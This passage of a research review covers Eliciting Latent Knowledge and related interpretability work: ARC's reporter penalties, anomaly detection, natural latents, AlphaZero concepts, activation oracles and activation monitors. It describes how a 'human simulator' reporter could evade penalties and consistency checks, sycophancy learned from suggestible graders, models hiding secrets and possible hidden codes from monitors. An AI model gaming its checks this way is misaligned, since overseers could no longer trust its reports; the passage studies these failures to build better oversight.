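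A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might look for the diamond by testing whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would give meaningless answers in a predictor that stores its knowledge differently. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty that increases with the number of predictors a reporter works with.

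A human simulator can avoid this penalty by memorizing the intended predictor and answering nonsensically when it is connected to any other. It only needs to check a random part of the connected predictor against its memorized description before each answer. This description takes up little space if the predictor is simple to describe, as even an enormous predictor can be. In the Game of Life, for example, three rules govern any number of cells. A realistic predictor would also need a description of the world's initial state, including what the predictor knows about human psychology, which is not simple. The authors doubted that this added complexity would make the penalty work, but they did not consider the question settled.

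Their last penalty is for inconsistency. If two episodes are nearly identical except that the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other, a reporter that mentions only the obvious tampering looks suspicious, even if each answer seems reasonable on its own.

A subtler check uses correlations. Suppose the vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of corrupting the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Repeatedly accessing one location in memory raises the chance of corruption to 49%. The predictor has learned this, but people haven't. When the vault takes this action, the predictor expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. The human simulator then has to explain a safe-looking diamond in half of the forecasts, and to a person the two explanations are equally likely:

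| Reported probability | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The camera is corrupted | 49% | 25% |
| The vault stops the robber | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |

The paper gives a 0.5% probability of "both" for the human simulator, but that figure is conditional on the diamond looking safe, which happens only half the time. With or without that condition, the probability is far below 6%. Human reasoning rarely uses both explanations because one is enough to account for the picture, and a penalty can target this pattern.

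The human simulator could adjust its answers to hide the pattern. To do this, it would have to know where human forecasts go wrong, and learning this from a huge predictor would be slow. But a model only twice the size of the human's might reveal the same errors with little computation, even if the predictor is a trillion times larger. The authors called their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and thought that some check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

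"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests handling a powerful AI at short notice by training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating a plan as problematic if any of them reports tampering. According to the paper, failed reporters would probably mostly repeat what people would believe, so a warning that people would not have given deserves attention. This still requires at least one reporter to flag the problem.

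### From translation to explanation

Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the overall picture. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

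By late 2022, ARC had turned to a different approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would first use episodes without tampering to explain why the diamond normally appears on camera, then check whether the same explanation applies to a new plan. The image of a diamond is a specific pattern of millions of pixels that stays consistent over time and across cameras, so something in the predictor must account for it. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

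If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the forecast looks the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag a plan with this outcome because the forecast has a different cause than usual, and nobody would have to find the predictor's concept of a diamond. It would therefore avoid translating the predictor's concepts into human terms, which a reporter has to do and which tools for putting a model's activations into words also attempt.

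ARC suggested testing the idea in the Game of Life. Two sensors sit 50 cells apart both horizontally and vertically. In every training example where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. The method should detect cases where two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

Avoiding translation can lead to false alarms, because an unusual cause may be harmless. If the vault's camera starts filming the diamond through a mirror, the picture has a new explanation but the diamond is safe. Somebody has to decide which warnings matter, and this may require the answers that ELK was supposed to provide.

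The method also needs a definition of "explanation". ARC did not expect to find proofs about large networks, so it looked for a weaker standard. Its researchers now try to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal overview, illustrates this with the question of how many numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC's kind of estimator starts from an even split among the unchecked numbers, so it adds only 20 to half of about a billion and stays very close to 50%. If the unchecked numbers are not evenly split, ARC expects there to be a structural reason that researchers could add to the estimator.

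The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made progress on networks with random weights. For one simple type, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. ARC also reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on several other estimation problems. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack. In the 2026 overview, ARC acknowledges that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving trained networks. It lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner" because nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

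In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who is again ARC's executive director, describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than producing the behaviour by training, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. His earlier 50% was about whether a solution to ELK is possible at all, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If the plan fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

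A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that such explanations would cover the behaviour that matters most. A model's scheming may contribute nothing to its performance in training, so a method with limited capacity would have to explain the scheming while ignoring countless other details that don't affect that performance either. Another participant, who has since returned to ARC, replied that ARC has much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than it had in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

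### Labels that describe the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) presents a more immediately practical attempt, which labels each training example with a description of its evaluator, then asks the trained model to answer for a better evaluator than any in the data. This method does not work directly on the model's internals.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on political articles with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, then asked it for unbiased writing. The model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases when the training articles were correctly labeled by slant, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so correct labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased data. The gain may be inflated because the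 AI that graded the results was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge users' answers to one-digit addition problems. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, so on average flattery earned about as many points as honesty. The researchers then tested the model with a label describing the evaluator as not suggestible at all. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, and its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. Results varied widely between runs, and the model remained sycophantic in three of the nine.

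The arithmetic test is much easier than ELK. Some of the evaluators in training rewarded honesty more than flattery, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. For the SmartVault's hard cases, no evaluator in the training data can tell an honest answer from one that is merely convincing.

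## When concepts can be translated, and attempts to do it

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a reason to doubt that a direct translator will always have something to translate. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have completely different internal structures.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from Quine's point and prove a theorem about when an agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model, whatever that model looks like.

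### A guarantee of translation

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. They agree on how likely every combination of values is, but Alice explains the combinations with a latent variable A and Bob with a latent variable B, which may look nothing like A.

Both latents must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once the latent is known. For example, a run of sixes from a loaded die gives reason to expect another six, but only because it is evidence about how the die is loaded. For someone who already knows how the die is loaded, the earlier rolls don't help predict the next one.

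The second condition, redundancy, applies only to Alice's latent. Someone who knows only X₁, or only X₂, must be able to work out A. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant, since any small patch of the frame reveals it. A latent that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that A is a function of B, whichever B Bob uses, if and only if A is natural.

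The proof assumes that A is natural, so Alice can compute it from X₁ with some rule f₁ or from X₂ with some rule f₂, and the two results always agree. Once the value of B is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since they are also always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, each value of B allows only one value of A. A is therefore a function of B.

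The other direction assumes that A is a function of every latent Bob might use. Bob may use any latent that satisfies mediation, and X₁ does, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. So A must be a function of X₁. By the same argument it must be a function of X₂, so A satisfies the redundancy condition.

Temperature, de Blanc's original example, fits the theorem well. Two chunks of a gas at equilibrium each contain so many molecules that the detailed state of either one gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates agree. If the chunks are not too close together, someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one from the details of the other, because the molecules move chaotically. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent. If de Blanc's agent replaces its atoms with quantum states, and the new model makes the same predictions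 about the two chunks and explains how they are related, then its variables must approximately determine the temperature. De Blanc had to search for a map between the two models without knowing whether a good one existed.

Real cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. In their example, Carol has a coin whose chance of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority side is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority as the first. Someone who sees only the second batch is uncertain about the first batch's majority by an average of 0.058 bits. The theorem limits the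 uncertainty of someone who knows the bias to twice that, or about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

Nearly all of that error comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair, for which the majority is close to a toss-up. A small average error can therefore hide a complete failure in rare cases, which is a problem for the SmartVault. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that perfectly faked footage is hiding a theft. A translation that gave no information about whether this had happened would have an error of only about 0.01 bits, less than in Carol's example. But a system that searches for plans with good-looking footage will look for exactly these cases.

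### Where the guarantee runs out

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires some quantity that can be determined from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent once that quantity is known. The freshness of milk is not a natural latent over its smell and its lumps, because neither a faint smell nor a lack of lumps settles whether the milk is fresh. Grouping the data can help. One roll of a loaded die reveals little about its bias, but 500 rolls reveal a lot, so the bias is nearly a natural latent over two groups of 500 rolls. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on such a grouping.

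Whether the diamond is safe is a harder case. Let X₁ and X₂ be the footage from two cameras, and suppose a thief could fake both. Then neither determines whether the diamond is there, so "the diamond looks safe" could be a natural latent over the footage even though "the diamond is safe" is not. The owners could choose other observables, such as the weight on the stand, but a thief may be able to fake those too.

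The agents also have to agree on their predictions, but a person and a powerful predictor often won't. In the vault where repeated access to one memory location corrupts the camera, the predictor accounts for a risk that people don't know about. Wentworth and Lorell allow Alice and Bob to disagree about other parts of the world, so people could still use the theorem wherever they predict as well as the AI does, though that is where they least need a reporter.

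Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. A would still be a function of B if Bob encrypted all his variables and stored the key among them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also doesn't limit how complex the function can be, and complexity penalties favor the human simulator once the direct translator becomes too large.

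The theorem does give some reason to expect overlap, because every latent that satisfies mediation contains at least the information in the natural latent. A system that predicts one part of the world from another, and can carry only limited information between them, may therefore tend to represent the natural latent and drop other information. Wentworth and Lorell offer this tendency as an intuition and have not proved it.

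### Teaching people a machine's concepts

When an AI has useful concepts that people lack, people could try to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself and plays better than any human. AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations.

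The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position. They took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into a chosen and a rejected line, they looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

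v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

A vector like this scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one throughout, so it may represent something AlphaZero is aiming for. When AlphaZero plans to avoid something, the chosen line instead scores no higher than the rejected one throughout.

Many of these vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To filter them, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could account for those vectors about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

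Four leading grandmasters took part in the human test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on those concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would play.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
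| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, sometimes in ways that break the usual rules of good play. In one line, White gives up the queen for two lesser pieces and continues developing. A grandmaster who had missed all four puzzles on this concept solved two of the four new ones. On another concept, playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

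The numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster's gain is a single puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of players who practised on random AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the final round. Schut and colleagues made this comparison only for the student network, which learned more from positions that illustrated the concept. The filter also kept only concepts that a weaker version of the same program could learn. The study is decent evidence that experts can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but it can't show what share of them humans can learn.

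The grandmasters learned from examples, without anyone having to name the concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines will need new words for each other's concepts. They demonstrate this by adding words to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent those words. One new word makes the model keep its answers within a length limit, another makes its answers more varied, and a third stands for what the model itself treats as a good response.

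Hewitt and colleagues argue, in part, that familiar words hide differences between human and machine concepts. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The same danger arises when a node called "diamond" changes what it stands for without anyone noticing. They acknowledge that a new name doesn't explain a concept. It also doesn't help much with narrow elicitation, where people ask about things they already have words for.

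### Putting activations into words

Other researchers train a second model to do the translation. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question in plain English, and answers the question. This is close to what ARC called a reporter. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four language models. Each oracle started as a copy of the model whose activations it would read.

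The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a model received at the start of a conversation, such as what tone it should take. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, it receives activations from a short stretch of text and predicts the words that come just before or after. The trainers know the right answer to every example because they have the text.

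The tests used models with secrets that did not appear in the text. Some had learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. Other models followed coded instructions that they would not reveal, and the oracle identified those in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. The oracles had never seen activations from models with this extra training, so they had learned something more general than their training tasks.

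However, an oracle could also do well by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as any reader of that text would. Such an oracle would be a kind of human simulator, and would miss any information the model has beyond the text. To check for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only a name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. For the three openly available models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. When asked directly, the openly available models answered over 80% of the questions correctly. So the oracles recover some information that isn't in the text, but miss most of it.

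Activation oracles often guess wrong, and they rarely express doubt because nobody trained them to. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improvements such as better training conversations and using activations from several layers at once, but it still lists text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that does not need known answers. It trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better both models score. In principle, this is a better incentive than ARC's baseline, because a description of what a human would believe would leave out anything else the activation contains, making the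 reconstruction less accurate.

The descriptions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so they could easily omit a rare but important fact. Descriptions can also score well without being true or even readable. The researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries, and the descriptions stayed readable afterward. They also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

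In one successful case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker well before it produced any Russian. The researchers then found training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

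But the descriptions often contain false claims about the text, and more training didn't reduce the error rate. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than details, or when they recur across neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure the error rate only for claims about the text, because there are no known correct answers about what a model believes.

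Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less weight on fully explaining how networks work and more on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may catch less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The errors above would make descriptions of activations a weak monitor on their own. An investigator can check a description against a transcript or the training data, as in the Russian case, but the owner of the SmartVault has nothing to check it against.

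### Found or invented structure

Christiano and colleagues have a more basic worry about interpretability. When the translation from a network's variables to human concepts is very complex, an interpreter can invent the structure it is looking for. With a long enough table, someone could pair every pattern of clouds with a position on a chessboard and conclude that the sky plays chess, even though the chess came entirely from the table. A language model that interprets activations is like a very large table, because it has learned a great deal about the world and can turn a few scraps of information into a plausible story, such as the one about the Korean chronicle.

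Experiments on the network can help tell the two apart. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt the activation from it, and used the difference to change the model's internal state. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the plan was not purely the interpreter's invention. But this test requires someone to know what the model should do if the description is true, and with a perfect fake, the predicted footage looks the same whether or not the description is true.

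The worry matters less if networks already use concepts close to ours, because the translation is then simple and leaves little room for invention. Wentworth and Lorell think this is largely true. They point out that researchers find many recognisable concepts inside networks, and that engineers can merge parts of different networks and get a working network. Earlier work also found human chess concepts, such as king safety, in AlphaZero. This is better evidence than similar findings in language models, because AlphaZero never learned from human games.

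In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. If this holds up, much of the apparent strangeness came from poor designs and weak tools, but Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis. A neuron that is easy to label may also still differ from the human concept on unusual inputs, as Hewitt and colleagues warn about sentiment.

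Other results suggest that the overlap is only partial. Schut and colleagues compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games. The raw positions were about equally varied, but in a late layer of AlphaZero's network, its games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, about 5% fewer. This is at most a hint, because both counts come from AlphaZero's network and a direction is only a rough stand-in for a concept. Karvonen and colleagues also cite experiments in which a model could explain another model's activations, but explained its own computations better than a different model did. If all networks shared the same concepts in the same form, a model would have less advantage in explaining itself.

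Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. Language models seemed to become more like us as they approached human ability, but a system that surpasses people may do so with concepts that people don't have. They also note that meaningless changes to a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, and nobody can explain why. Their prediction rests on argument rather than measurement, and the grandmasters' results show that people can follow a stronger system at least part of the way. But the SmartVault's owners need the translation to work where the AI's knowledge most exceeds their own, which is where Hewitt and colleagues expect the concepts to differ.
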